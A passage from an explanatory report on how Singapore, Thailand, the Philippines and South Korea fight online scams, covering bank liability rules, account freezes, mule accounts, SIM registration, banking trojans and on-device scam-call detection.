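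Scammers may also have moved to banks with fewer safeguards. Singapore's disputes centre for financial customers received 94 scam and fraud claims against digital banks in the first eight months of 2025, up from 42 in all of 2024, so the monthly rate more than tripled (Chor, 2025, *Scam, fraud claims against digital banks in S'pore on the rise*). The claims came to only S$2.5 million, and digital banks may simply have gained customers. But the seven major banks' rapid-withdrawal rule does not cover digital banks.

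## Thailand: mule accounts, SIM cards and the compounds' internet supply

Unlike Singapore, Thailand borders Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, and Thai bank accounts, SIM cards, power lines and internet cables have helped keep the compounds running. A worker in Myawaddy, Myanmar, who defrauds someone in Bangkok needs an internet connection to send messages, phone numbers to register profiles and a Thai bank account to receive the money. The Thai government has tried to cut off all three.

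Thailand had 402,542 online cases from October 2023 to November 2024, with losses of 42.66 billion baht (about $1.3 billion), or about 100 million baht a day. The figures come from a 2025 paper by Mantri Utchin, a vice-president of the Supreme Court, on the rule of law and the country's cybercrime decrees.

### Who pays under the 2025 decree

Thailand's main law against online fraud is an emergency decree, which the cabinet can issue without waiting for parliament. It took effect in March 2023, and an amendment took effect on 13 April 2025. The amendment introduced shared liability, an idea Thai officials took from Singapore, according to The Nation's *Thai emergency decree on cybercrime inspired by Singaporean guidelines*.

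Banks, payment companies, cryptocurrency exchanges, phone companies and social media platforms may now have to compensate victims. A company escapes liability if it can prove that it followed its regulator's anti-fraud standards, according to *New Regulation on Technology Crimes* by the law firm Rajah & Tann. The burden of proof is on the companies, according to the Thai government's cabinet summary (2025). This helps victims, who can't see what went wrong inside a bank.

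Suppose a victim sends 400,000 baht (about $12,000) to an account that the authorities had listed as a mule account. The receiving bank should have closed that account, so it would struggle to prove that it had followed the rules. If nobody had listed the account and every company had met its standards, the victim could recover only money that a bank had frozen.

The Thai rule covers more than Singapore's. It includes social media platforms, and its definition of technology crime covers any fraud committed with a computer, so it does not exclude people who made the transfer themselves. How much this will help them is uncertain. In *The Responsibility of Banks in the Case of Online Financial Fraud* (2025), the law lecturer Suwalak Khanpruksa found no court precedent on a bank's liability in such cases. Courts will divide the loss according to each party's negligence, and a deputy governor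 of the Bank of Thailand, the central bank, told the Bangkok Post (April 2025) that negligent victims may have to bear all of it. A romance-baiting victim who ignored several warnings from a bank could easily be found negligent.

The decree also fines companies up to 500,000 baht (about $15,000) for disobeying an order to block an account. That is a small sum for a large bank, but a manager responsible for the failure can go to prison for up to a year, according to LawPlus' *Financial Institutions and Business Operators Are Liable to Damages* (2025).

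### From a victim's call to a freeze

The 2023 decree set out how banks should freeze stolen money, according to the English translation published by the Office of the Council of State of Thailand. When a victim calls, the bank suspends the transfer and enters the case in a system that all banks share. Every bank the money has reached must then suspend it immediately. The victim has 72 hours to file a complaint with the police, at any station or online. The police then have seven days to order a longer freeze, and if they don't, the banks must release the money. A victim's call can therefore hold money for up to ten days without a police order. Banks can also freeze money for up to seven days on their own suspicion.

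The shared system matters because money moves through mule accounts within minutes, as it did in the Punjab network. In a hypothetical case, a victim sends 300,000 baht at 2 pm, the first two account operators each forward it after 10 minutes, and the third uses it to buy cryptocurrency.

| Victim calls at | Where the money is | What a freeze can do |
|---|---|---|
| 2.05 pm | First mule account | Save all of it |
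| 2.15 pm | Second mule account | Save it if that bank acts within five minutes |
| 2.25 pm | Third mule account | Save it if that bank acts within five minutes |
| 2.35 pm | A cryptocurrency wallet | Usually nothing, though investigators can follow the coins |

If each bank had to phone the next, and each call took 15 minutes, the banks would fall further behind with every transfer. Real gangs also split the money among several accounts at each step, so one alert has to reach many banks at once.

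The 2025 amendment set up a joint centre for the police, the central bank, the anti-money-laundering office and other agencies. The centre takes victims' reports and can suspend transactions immediately if there is credible evidence of a crime. It also lists people and cryptocurrency wallets connected with fraud, which banks and exchanges must refuse to serve. The amendment removed the detailed freezing procedure from the decree and left regulators to write their own, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Amends Emergency Decree on Technology Crime* (2025), so freezing deadlines can now change without a new law.

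Quick freezes work best when the victim notices the fraud within minutes, for example after paying a fake shop. Romance-baiting victims usually report the fraud too late for a freeze to save their money, though their reports can still stop other people's payments into the same account.

### Making mule accounts and SIM cards harder to use

The Bank of Thailand has also tried to make mule accounts less useful. Customers must pass a face or fingerprint check to transfer more than 50,000 baht (about $1,500) through a banking app, according to Thailandblog's *BoT comes with new guidelines against online fraud*. A gang that has bought someone's account and phone also needs that person's face or fingerprint for larger transfers. It could keep the account holder nearby, try face-swapping software or split the money into transfers below the threshold.

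A daily limit makes splitting harder. Fintech News Singapore reported that in August 2025 the central bank told banks to cap individual customers' digital transfers at 50,000 baht a day, with adjustments for each customer's usual transactions. The 300,000 baht in the example could pass through a chain of three accounts without a cap, but a gang trying to move it within a day under the cap would need six accounts at each step, or 18 in all. The effect in practice is probably smaller because gangs can look for accounts with higher limits.

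The cap also applies to victims. Someone with a daily limit of 50,000 baht would need 20 days to send a million baht to a fake trading platform, which gives the bank or a relative more chances to intervene. In August 2026 the central bank and the banks' association added limits for minors, as Wong (2026) reported in *Bank Of Thailand Caps Bank Transfer Limits To Combat Online Scams*. Guidelines in force since 17 December 2025 require banks to guard against fraud at every stage, especially the use of mule accounts, according to Mondaq's *Thailand issues mandatory guidelines enhancing digital fraud controls*.

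SIM cards matter too, because whoever controls the phone number usually controls the banking app. In February 2025 the digital ministry announced that the name on a mobile banking account must match the name registered for the phone number (Tomas, 2025, *Thailand Introduces New Mobile Banking Rules to Combat Scam Gangs*). Gangs could previously combine one person's account with another's SIM, but now they need both from the same person, which makes recruiting mules harder. The rule could inconvenience honest customers whose phone numbers are registered to a relative.

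The 2023 decree made it a crime to let someone else use a bank account or SIM if the owner knew, or should have known, that it would be used for a crime. The penalty is up to three years in prison, and brokers who advertise or trade accounts face two to five years. The 2025 amendment added penalties for phone shops that register SIMs incorrectly when they should suspect misuse.

Phone companies must also screen texts for signs of fraud and suspend numbers when the telecommunications regulator orders it. Suspension is useful against the compounds because a phone company can disable a Thai number used by a worker in Myawaddy without anyone crossing the border. But the compound can switch to another SIM, or use Wi-Fi and a messaging account that is already registered.

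### The freezes of September 2025

In September 2025, banks in Thailand froze the accounts of thousands of people who were not involved in fraud. Over a weekend, shopkeepers, street vendors and workers found that they could not use their money, and people queued at cash machines to withdraw what they could, according to Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025).

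The cause was a decision to trace stolen money further. *BOT, TCSD and banks hold urgent talks Sunday* (The Nation, 2025) reports that Daranee Saeju, an assistant governor of the Bank of Thailand, said the affected accounts had received transfers from mule accounts, and that the authorities and banks had widened their tracing. The aim was to recover more money for victims, but mules also spend money at ordinary businesses. If a mule pays a noodle seller 100 baht by QR code, the seller becomes part of the money trail. Each further step brings in more people like the seller and usually less of the stolen money.

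Banks were flagging about 10,000 accounts a week that month, according to Pattaya Mail's *Bank of Thailand speeds up account unfreezing* (2025). The central bank did not say how many belonged to innocent people. Even if nine in ten were real mule accounts, the banks would have frozen about 1,000 accounts belonging to innocent people every week.

At first, only 11 of 100 complaints to the national hotline, 1441, led to an immediate release. Daranee blamed the limits of the verification process, so the other 89 callers were not necessarily mules. A government hotline took 600 to 700 calls on the morning of 14 September, according to The Phuket Express' *Thai banks and central bank hold urgent meeting* (2025).

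The freezes were meant to make stolen money easier to trace, but they also pushed honest people towards cash, which banks can't trace. Some merchants began to insist on cash, and the central bank later attributed unusually high cash withdrawals that month to fear of the freezes, according to Thairath's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026).

Thai PBS World's *Legal opinions on the freezing of bank accounts* quotes two lawyers. Nitithorn Kaewto asked why banks froze whole accounts instead of only the suspicious sum, and whether vendors were supposed to ask customers if their money came from a mule account. Anusorn Arsurapong pointed out that cheques drawn on a frozen account could bounce, which is a crime in Thailand, and asked who would be responsible for the damage if the customer was innocent.

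Under the 15 September correction, banks would hold only the amount linked to fraud, notify the customer, and release innocent people's money within four hours to one working day, instead of three to seven days. They were also developing a system to release such money without waiting for a complaint, according to The Nation's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025). Staff would check cases three times a day, starting with accounts that held only 100 to 500 baht and merchants who regularly received payments for food or goods.

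The most important change was to hold only the suspicious sum. The noodle seller may still lose the use of 100 baht for a day but can buy the next day's ingredients. The correction did not resolve Anusorn's question about compensation.

Mantri had already pointed out that the decrees give officials and banks wide discretion without clear guidelines or enough court review, and warned that this risks stigmatising innocent people. The paper recommends an independent committee to review freezes, an appeal system and public reports on how the authorities use their powers. Regular reports would have shown how many innocent customers the wider tracing was affecting before they had to complain on social media.

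### Returning the frozen money

Freezing money helps a victim only if someone eventually returns it. A regulation in force since 12 August 2026 lets a committee of the Anti-Money Laundering Office do this without a court order. Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Establishes New Refund Process for Victims of Tech Crimes* (2026) describes the steps:

1. Banks report the frozen accounts to the office, with the names, amounts and transaction numbers.
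2. The office publishes the accounts in the Government Gazette and writes to the victims it can identify.
3. Victims have 90 days to claim. Account holders can object during the same period by showing that the money has nothing to do with the crime.
4. The committee decides, and anyone dissatisfied has 30 days to go to the civil court.
5. Once the decision is final, banks must release the money within seven days.

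Even if the committee decided on the day claims closed, a victim could wait about four months. For an account published on the first day of the regulation, the court deadline would end on 10 December 2026, so it is too early to judge whether the process works.

The wait gives people like the noodle seller time to object, but the victim may need the money for rent. Foreigners will find it harder to claim because they first have to learn that a Thai bank is holding their money, although the rules provide for letters abroad. If nobody claims the money within ten years, it goes to the anti-money-laundering fund, but the owner can still ask for it.

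The process can return only money that the banks froze, so a victim whose money was converted to cryptocurrency before the freeze has nothing to claim.

### Cutting power, fuel and internet

Thailand also directly controlled some of the compounds' supplies, because Myanmar's border towns bought electricity and internet service from the Thai side. On 5 February 2025 the Thai government cut electricity, fuel and internet to five places in Myanmar, including Myawaddy. The fuel cut mattered because a compound with diesel can run its own generators.

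The blackout probably contributed to about 7,000 people leaving the border compounds that month, but China was also pressing the armed groups that control the area to release people, so it isn't known how many would have left without it. The blackout also affected ordinary residents of the border towns, who used the same power lines.

It did less to keep the remaining compounds offline, because many turned to Starlink, the satellite internet service from Elon Musk's SpaceX. Its rooftop dishes connect without a Thai cable. In October 2025 Starlink said it had cut off more than 2,500 terminals near scam compounds.

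Starlink is better placed than a phone company to act against a compound, because its network must track roughly where each terminal is. But location alone does not show who is using a terminal. In a country at war, a clinic or a family near a compound may also depend on Starlink, so the company would need other evidence before disconnecting a terminal in a town.

The shutdown did not keep scammers off the network for long. According to the Associated Press' *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026), satellite images showed at least 25 new compounds deep inside Myanmar since the late-2025 border crackdown. Devices at 13 or more of them connected through Starlink between early March and the end of May 2026. The number using Starlink may be higher, because the device data covered only a sample. Starlink was also Myanmar's largest internet provider. It did not answer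 the agency's detailed questions but has said publicly that it cooperates with law enforcement.

Thailand has less influence over the new sites. It could cut off Myawaddy's electricity, but it has no similar control over compounds far from the border that use generators and satellite internet. Pressure on these compounds now depends on Starlink, diesel suppliers and the armed groups that control the territory.

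### The companies that carry the traffic

Satellite dishes are only part of the compounds' internet supply. The Associated Press also analysed a year of data on more than 200,000 connections from devices at four Myanmar compounds linked to entities under US sanctions. The data came from International Justice Mission, an anti-trafficking organisation. A company registered in the United States carried one in five of the signals, a far larger share than companies from any other country outside the region.

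The companies included Cogent Communications, AT&T, Oracle and DigitalOcean. Some rent out servers, so part of this traffic may have come from VPNs or other software on rented machines rather than from an ordinary internet line. The Associated Press found no evidence that the companies had broken the law. The companies said they could not see the content their networks carried and that they acted on valid reports of abuse.

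That defence is reasonable for message content, since a carrier can't read an encrypted WhatsApp message to a tailor in Kurdistan and should not try. But a carrier can learn that a customer's server is receiving thousands of connections from a known compound without reading any messages. If an organisation like International Justice Mission supplies the addresses and times, the carrier can identify the customer and ask for an explanation. UpCloud, a Finnish company with servers in the United States, reviewed its procedures after the agency contacted it.

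Disconnecting an address too quickly can also destroy evidence. Investigators may learn more by first asking the carrier which customer paid for the server, since that customer may have rented others.

### What happened to losses

By May 2026, average scam losses had fallen from about 100 million baht a day to about 25 million, according to police figures in Thairath's *Ministry of Digital Economy Reports Scam Losses Decline* (2026). The ministry credited tougher enforcement. Weekly police figures from the same summer support the lower number and show where losses fell.

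| Period | Cases or victims per day | Losses per day | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 to November 2024 | 943 | 100 million baht | 106,000 baht |
| One week in June 2026 | Just over 700 | 23 million baht | About 32,000 baht |
| 19 to 25 July 2026 | About 850 | 25 million baht | About 30,000 baht |

The June figures come from *Fraudsters Scam Over 5000 Victims Out Of 160 Million Baht* (Tomas, 2026). The July losses come from *Cyber Police Scam Alert* (Tomas, 2026), and the July count of nearly 6,000 scams comes from DVB. The daily and average figures are calculated from these totals.

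The number of cases fell by between a tenth and a quarter, while the average loss fell by about 70%, much as in Singapore's phishing cases. Transfer caps, face checks and faster freezes should reduce the average loss more than the number of cases.

The mix of scams may also have changed, since in the July week the police warned about fake shopping deals, which usually take small sums. Weekly counts also miss many romance-baiting victims, who tend to lose the most and report late. These problems would have to be enormous to account for 75 million baht a day, so the figures are good evidence that losses fell substantially, but they can't show which measure was responsible.

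Thai authorities closed more than 351,000 mule accounts between October 2025 and June 2026, about 1,300 a day, and froze criminal assets worth 3.6 billion baht, according to Xinhua's *Thailand closes over 351,000 mule accounts in 9-month scam crackdown* (2026). The frozen assets also cover other economic crimes, so victims of online scams can't expect to recover all of the money.

The government credits the same nine-month campaign with preventing 82 million baht in losses and helping 862 victims. That is about three days of losses at the 2026 rate and roughly one day's victims. Any much larger benefit from closing mule accounts would have come from making fraud slower and more expensive for gangs, which is harder to measure than money saved in a particular case. The high number of closures can also mean that gangs still find new accounts easily.

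Gangs that lose accounts can use more cash, which the authorities have also begun to monitor. Reporting rules for withdrawals of 5 million baht or more have cut large withdrawals by about 35%, and the central bank planned to extend the rules in October 2026 to deposits above that amount.

Thai loss figures are a poor measure of whether cutting off the compounds' power and internet worked, because they count only people who complain to the Thai police. Koorimannil worked in eastern Myanmar, but the people he wrote to lived in countries such as Turkey, Poland and Argentina. If the blackout had stopped his messages for a week, the resulting drop in losses would not have shown up in the Thai figures.

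## The Philippines: the gambling-hub ban and new duties for banks

Thailand tried to cut off scam compounds in neighbouring countries, while the Philippines had them in its own cities, within a state-licensed industry. Philippine Offshore Gaming Operators (POGOs) ran online casinos and sports betting for players abroad. The government has since banned POGOs, and the central bank has given banks new duties to protect customers from fraud.

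### How a gambling licence sheltered scams

The Congress of the Philippines' *Republic Act No. 12312* (2025), which banned the industry, lists what licensed suppliers provided to gambling operators, including customer service, marketing, customer verification, payment systems and office space. A scam compound needs nearly the same things. Gambling staff also had work visas, so there was an innocent explanation for an office full of foreigners working at computers all night.

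UN officials recently visited a former scam centre in Manila, a few hundred metres from government offices and embassies. Gil's *Deepfakes, voice cloning and weaponised AI* reports that the Presidential Anti-Organized Crime Commission now has its offices there but has left some rooms as they were. The bosses had a karaoke room, a gaming hall, and a torture chamber for trafficked workers who missed their quotas. Their guest book for the entertainment rooms includes the names of politicians, police officers and local officials. These names help explain how the site survived so close to the authorities, though they do not prove that any guest took a bribe or knew about the torture.

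After the first raid, investigators had 36 hours to file charges. "How do you prove a cybercrime in 36 hours? It is not possible," the commission's operations director said. To do so, they would have had to work out who used which computer, gain access to the chats, and match an invented persona to a victim who might live abroad and still believe in the investment. Trafficking is easier to prove quickly because the witnesses are in the building, provided they are not too afraid to speak.

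### The ban and what came after it

President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. announced the ban in July 2024 and issued an executive order that November. He signed the ban into law in October 2025, according to Cabato's *Marcos signs law making Pogo ban permanent*. A later president could have withdrawn the order without Congress, but only Congress can repeal the law.

A first offence under the ban carries six to eight years in prison and a fine of at least 15 million pesos (about $250,000). Offences include renting out a building for offshore gambling and possessing equipment for it. Recruiting people for offshore gambling counts as human trafficking. Officials who take part receive the maximum penalty and lose their jobs and retirement benefits.

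The law should make the 36-hour deadline easier to meet, because police who find a working betting operation no longer need to find a defrauded victim. But the law covers only games of chance and sports betting. If a gang closes its casino and keeps running romance-baiting scams, prosecutors still have to prove fraud or trafficking.

The labour department must retrain Filipino employees and help them find work. Foreign employees lose their visas, and the authorities must deport them directly to their home countries. Direct deportation makes it harder for a recruiter to send them on to another compound, but it could also send trafficked workers home before anyone has asked what happened to them. Gil reports that, more than a year after the ban, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime was still helping the commission write procedures for identifying and repatriating victims.

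Police say large scam hubs have declined since 2024 but that smaller groups now use some of their equipment. In May 2026 the national police chief, Jose Melencio Nartatez Jr., warned of "guerrilla-style distribution" of machines taken from closed hubs, the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism (PCIJ) reported in an investigation published in June. The machines include text blasters, which send messages to every phone nearby. Police had recently arrested two former hub workers who were selling three text blasters, and in 2025 they arrested a former hub security guard for selling similar devices.

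A few arrests show that some equipment left the hubs this way, but not how much. Smugglers also bring such devices into the country, and other people build them from parts bought online.

### What SIM registration could not stop

The Philippines had already tried to make scam texts traceable through the SIM Registration Act, which requires every SIM card to be registered under a name so that police can find the owner of a number used for fraud. Scammers responded by setting up fake registration sites to collect people's personal details, as FinTech Alliance.ph's *DICT* reports. The telecommunications regulator said registration was no "silver bullet", according to *SIM registration ‘not silver bullet’ vs text scams*.

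Complaints to the police's cybercrime group about text scams fell from 224 in 2023 to 119 in 2024, then rose to 122 in 2025. Officials told PCIJ that scam messages from random numbers had dropped, and credited registration and public awareness campaigns. So few victims go to the police that the complaints are weak evidence of whether text scams have become more or less common.

The phone companies' figures show how much fraud remained. Smart, one of the two largest, blocked more than 955 million scam texts in the first quarter of 2026, or over 10 million a day, and blacklisted nearly 200,000 numbers, according to InsiderPH's *Smart blocks nearly 1 billion scam texts as fake tower threats*. Any Philippine numbers on that blacklist should have been registered to a user.

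SIM registration shows who signed up for a card, but someone else may be using it. A gang can buy a registered card from its owner, just as it buys a mule account, or register one with false documents. Gangs can also avoid the law by using foreign cards, like those that the Punjab gang couriered to Manila.

Some scammers no longer need a SIM because they use an IMSI catcher, a portable device that imitates a phone tower, to send texts directly to phones within about 500 metres. The message can carry a bank's name, so the phone files it in the same thread as the bank's genuine texts. It never crosses the phone company's network, so its filters cannot block it. Garrett Silao, the security chief at Globe, Smart's main rival, told PCIJ that attackers adopted the method because the companies had begun blocking texts with links.

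Smart (2026) tells customers that a sudden drop from 5G to an older network such as 2G, followed by a suspicious text, may indicate a fake tower. The person running the tower has to be nearby, so police have a chance to arrest them. Since 2025, police have caught at least 22 people selling or using these devices, but the people behind the fake websites are often abroad.

### Why texted passwords fail

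In May 2026 a woman PCIJ calls Marie received a text, in her bank's usual thread, about expiring reward points. She followed the link, chose a phone and entered her card details to pay 55 pesos for shipping. She also entered the one-time password her bank had texted her. The scammers charged more than 19,000 pesos (about $320) to her card abroad. Her bank treated the charge as valid because she had entered the code, and made her pay.

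The code showed only that somebody had read the text. It could not show that Marie knew what she was paying for.

Scammers can also take the code without asking for it. In April 2026 the security company Infoblox and ChongLuaDao described a banking trojan for Android phones, a malicious program disguised as an ordinary app. A caller posing as an official sends the victim to a fake government website and talks them through installing the app and ignoring the phone's warnings. The scammer can then watch the phone remotely, collect passwords, read texts and use the camera and microphone.

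One Filipino victim, Albert, took a call from someone who knew his name, address and social security number and offered to help him update the agency's app. Within 90 minutes, the scammers had emptied three bank accounts and two e-wallets, taking more than a million pesos (about $17,000) of his savings, according to a Rappler report republished by MEXC.

Infoblox links the trojan to K99 Triumph City, a compound in Sihanoukville, Cambodia. Captives there contacted ChongLuaDao in late 2025 and, after their rescue, supplied screenshots of private group chats. The chats contained web addresses that Infoblox was already tracking as part of the trojan's network. This is strong evidence that people in the compound used the trojan, though they probably did not make it. Infoblox believes that a Chinese-speaking supplier serves several compounds, so the others could still use the trojan if K99 were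 shut down.

The campaigns reached at least 21 countries. Their fake sites and apps imitated Openbank in Spain, Kasikorn Bank in Thailand and a Moroccan bank. Infoblox also published screenshots of an operator withdrawing a victim's money from BBVA Mexico. The Philippine examples imitated government bodies, including the Social Security System. Customers of other banks are also at risk, because a scammer who controls the phone can use any banking app on it.

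### A real face on the right phone

The trojan also defeats some face checks. It covers the screen with a fake identity check, and the victim looks into the camera as instructed. Meanwhile, the operator uses the face scan to get into the real banking app, reads the texted code and moves the money.

Banks usually defend face checks with liveness detection, which tests whether the camera is filming a living person rather than a photograph, mask or deepfake. According to Biometric Update's *Philippines moves toward stronger biometric security as OTP risks mount*, the central bank proposed in 2026 to accept face and other biometric checks run on banks' own servers if the banks control the risks. Newswav's *Draft order pushes banks to drop OTPs for biometrics* reports that the draft calls for liveness detection and extra checks on high-risk steps such as changing devices.

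Liveness detection is a sensible defence against face-swapping software such as Haotian, but it helps much less when the real customer is in front of the camera, using their usual phone at home. In that case, a banking app would have to detect that another program is covering the screen or controlling the phone, and then stop.

The trojan's supplier seems to be preparing for harder checks. Infoblox found control panels that appeared to be for testing facial recognition and for adding AI chatbots and deepfake voices. The panels are a further sign that compounds can obtain synthetic voices, but not that anyone used one on a victim.

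### What banks now have to do

The Anti-Financial Account Scamming Act, which Marcos signed in July 2024, made it a crime to obtain people's account details by deception. It also covers money mules, including people who lend their accounts to others. In 2025 the central bank set out detailed duties under the Act.

The Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas' *Circular No. 1213* (2025) requires automatic fraud monitoring at banks and e-wallet companies that handle at least 75 million pesos (about $1.3 million) in online transactions a month. The system must use both fixed rules and machine learning to look for rapid transfers, unexpected locations, blacklisted devices and departures from the customer's habits. Customers also get a kill switch and a money lock like those in Singapore. After a customer changes their phone, number or email address, the bank must restrict payments for 24 hours, though it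 may shorten this period if it uses strong authentication and accepts the risk.

These duties help to different degrees against the three kinds of fraud.

| Safeguard | Fake bank page | Trojan on the victim's phone | Romance baiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No texted codes for high-risk payments | Removes a code that scammers can ask for | Removes a code they can read, but they still control the phone | No effect, because the victim approves the payment |
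| 24-hour pause after a change of phone | Delays a scammer who registers another phone | Nothing to trigger it if the scammer uses the victim's phone | Nothing to trigger it |
| Money lock | Protects the locked savings | Safest if only a branch can unlock them | The victim can unlock them |
| Monitoring of payments | May catch an unusual payment | May catch rapid transfers, though each bank sees only its own | May catch a large transfer, but probably not modest instalments |

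When a payment gets through, the Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas' *Circular No. 1215* (2025) lets banks hold the disputed money for five days and extend the hold by up to 25 more. Only a court can extend it further. A customer's complaint, a bank's own monitoring or a request from another bank can start the process. Banks then trace the money from account to account, as in Thailand, but hold only the disputed amount.

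The rules fit romance baiting poorly. They treat a payment as "social engineering" only if a scammer has obtained someone's account details and gained unauthorised access. When victims send the money themselves, the rules help only if the bank classifies the transfer as unusual or without a clear economic purpose. A retiree's sudden transfer of a million pesos should qualify, but the sixth of ten regular payments might look normal. Most credit card payments are excluded, so a hold would not have helped Marie either.

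Since 9 July 2026, many banks, e-wallet companies and cryptocurrency firms have had to report to the central bank every month on funds they have temporarily held, according to DivinaLaw's *Guidelines on the Submission of the Report on Temporarily-Held Funds* (2026). If the central bank published the totals and how much of the money turned out to be legitimate, customers could see how often the holds affect innocent people.

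The central bank can also investigate accounts if it has a "well-founded belief" that someone has broken the Act, according to Daily Guardian's *BSP Enforces AFASA Rules to Combat Financial Scams*. In July 2026 the central bank agreed to share information with the justice department to speed up scam cases, according to Newsbytes.PH's *BSP gives DOJ access to financial data for scam investigations* (2026). Account records could help prosecutors connect a raided site to its victims, though probably not within 36 hours.

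### The June 2026 deadline and who pays

Larger banks and e-wallet companies had until 25 June 2026 to replace passwords sent by text or email for high-risk transactions, according to Newsbytes.PH's *BSP deadline for stronger digital banking authentication takes effect* (2026). They could switch to biometrics, physical security keys or checks that become stricter when something looks unusual. GMA News reported in January that some banks had asked for more time, but the central bank kept the date.

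In March, only about a third of the more than 130 members of a financial technology association had begun to move away from texted codes, according to Manila Bulletin (2026). The e-wallet GCash introduced codes inside its app on 22 June, three days before the deadline. *Goodbye, SMS OTPs* (Crescini, 2026) still described banks and e-wallets as "moving away" from texted codes almost three weeks after the deadline. No published count shows how many met it, but these reports suggest the change was incomplete.

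Codes inside an app are harder to steal through the phone network. But if the customer still has to type the code, scammers can request it on a fake page, as they did with Marie. According to Fintech News Philippines, companies may also keep texting codes for low-risk transactions, judging the risk by the amount, the recipient and the customer's habits. A bank could decide that a 19,000-peso purchase was low-risk.

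A bank that missed the deadline faces a presumption of negligence and would have to repay the loss, according to GMA News. But Amie Perez, a financial crime lawyer, told PCIJ that the Act does not make a bank liable if it exercised the required diligence. The customer then bears the loss, as in Singapore.

Better authentication could weaken a victim's claim. Banks already reject complaints from people who typed in a texted code, and a customer whose face approved the payment may find it even harder to argue that it was unauthorised. Banks should therefore have to examine whether malware was controlling the phone before they rely on a successful face check.

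In October 2026, four months after the deadline, the Bank of the Philippine Islands attributed 39% of fraudulent transactions in the country's banking industry, and 36% of the losses, to deception of customers (Quiambao, 2026, *Social engineering drives 39% of PH banking fraud*). The figures include people who revealed their details and people who sent the money themselves. Replacing texted codes can help those who revealed their details, but those who sent the money themselves will pass any identity check the bank sets.

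## Scam-call detection in South Korea

In voice phishing, a caller poses as a prosecutor, a bank employee or a relative to get money. South Korea's phone companies try to stop these scams before any payment by warning customers during the call. Losses in 2024 were 854.5 billion won (about $625 million), according to *Real-time on-device vishing detection and anti-deepvoice protection*, a case study by GSMA, the mobile industry's trade association. In 2025 they reached a record 1.26 trillion won ($920 million), or 53.84 million won ($39,000) per victim (최, *보이스피싱 피해 1.2조 역대 최대*, 2026). In the first seven months of 2026 they fell to 361.4 billion won, from 776.6 billion in the same period of 2025 (이데일리, *AI로 의심 번호 거르고 변작기 단속했더니…피싱 피해 `절반`*, 2026).

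Some of the gangs run call centres and money laundering together from Cambodia (Financial News, *Voice Phishing Losses Near 1 Trillion Won*, 2025). Callers posing as prosecutors have to sound Korean, so these groups have a reason to recruit South Koreans. In January 2026, police flew home Korean members of a group that had committed scams and robberies in Cambodia (Financial News, *Massive crackdown on phishing crimes over five months*, 2026).

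Victims can't always check the caller's story. Gangs persuade them to install malicious apps that redirect their calls, so someone who hangs up and dials 112, the police emergency number, reaches the gang again.

### From speech to a warning

The phone company LG Uplus offers a call app, ixi-O, that runs four programs on the user's phone to detect scam calls. In one such scam, a fake prosecutor says criminals have used the victim's bank account and tells her to move her savings to a safe one. The first program picks out the parts of the call that contain speech, and the second turns them into text. The third, a small language model, checks the text for signs of voice phishing, and the fourth checks whether the voice is synthetic. LG Uplus trained the language model on real scam calls from the police and the National Forensic Service after removing personal details, according to GSMA's *Real-time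 On-device Vishing Detection and Anti-DeepVoice Protection* (2025).

Speech recognition makes many mistakes on scam calls. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *I know my data doesn't leave my phone*, built a prototype at KAIST, a South Korean university. Its speech recogniser, trained on 11 million Korean voice samples, still got 14.7% of the words wrong in recordings of scam calls. The prototype's second model, which detects scams, can tolerate this if "prosecutor", "safe account" and "tell nobody" are transcribed correctly. It sorted transcripts into scams and ordinary calls with 94.23% accuracy. Those transcripts came from a government agency, so the two models together might do worse on live calls.

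A single suspicious sentence is weak evidence of a scam, because real banks also talk about accounts and transfers. *Detecting Voice Phishing with Precision* (2025) describes an earlier detector by the same researchers that scored the whole conversation. It split the transcript into blocks of equal length, and a language model estimated how likely each block was to come from a scam. The detector classified the call as a scam if at least a set number of blocks reached a set likelihood.

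If a warning required, for example, three blocks of a call to score above 80%, a real bank's call about a late payment might contain one such block and trigger no warning. The fake prosecutor's call would trigger one because he would pass 80% when he mentioned the crime, when he demanded secrecy and when he asked for the transfer. Requiring only two blocks would warn the woman sooner but would also interrupt more honest calls.

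*Towards Safer Calls for Everyone* (Kang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that open language models of all sizes were poor at identifying the topic of a call and the structure of the dialogue.

### What the customer sees

KT and SK Telecom, the other two big phone companies, offer similar services, and so does the phone maker Samsung.

| Company and app | What the app checks | Warning |
|---|---|---|
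| LG Uplus, ixi-O | Words, synthetic voices, known scammers' voices | Pop-up and alert sound |
| KT, Whowho | Words, synthetic voices, known scammers' voices | "Caution" or "warning" |
| SK Telecom, A.dot Phone | Words and, since March 2026, known scammers' voices | "Suspicious" or "danger", with a pop-up, sound or vibration |
| Samsung, Phone app on newer Galaxy phones | Words in calls from unknown numbers | "Suspicious" or "warning" |

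Customers have to switch on SK Telecom's service, which launched in late 2025. It ignores calls from saved contacts and registered businesses, according to Financial News' *SKT* (2025), so it would miss a scam call that appeared to come from a saved number. After a suspicious call, the app labels the number and warns the customer before they call it back.

A warning may not help a frightened person if a scammer posing as a prosecutor has told them to ignore it. In April 2026, SK Telecom began letting customers register up to ten relatives or friends, who get an immediate alert when its Adot Phone app suspects a scam. DigitalToday's *SKT adds family care feature to Adot Phone to alert guardians* reports that these contacts don't need the app or an SK Telecom contract. A daughter who gets an alert could ring her mother's neighbour while the scammer is still on the line.

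Google introduced a comparable service in its Phone app on Pixel phones in the United States in November 2024. It also analyses calls on the phone itself, skips saved contacts and is off by default. It beeps during the call to tell the other person that the feature is on, which is fair to honest callers but also alerts scammers.

### Recognising a synthetic voice

LG Uplus added its synthetic-voice check, Anti-DeepVoice, in June 2025. The company says the check needs five seconds of speech and that it trained the software on 3,000 hours of calls (Asia Business Daily, *Catching Voice Phishing in Just 5 Seconds... LG Uplus Commercializes 'Anti-DeepVoice'*). According to LG Uplus, the check looks for abnormal high frequencies that speech-generating software leaves and people can't hear, and ignores the meaning of the words (Asia Business Daily, *"Free AI Phishing Blocker"... LG Uplus Aims for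 6 Million ixi-O Users*).

KT combines a similar check with speaker recognition. Its app compares the caller's voice with voiceprints, numerical descriptions of a voice, derived from recordings of real scammers. The voiceprints can identify a known scammer who speaks in his own voice. If he converts his voice, it should no longer match, but the other check may detect traces of the conversion. A new recruit speaking in his own voice passes both checks and can be detected only from what he says.

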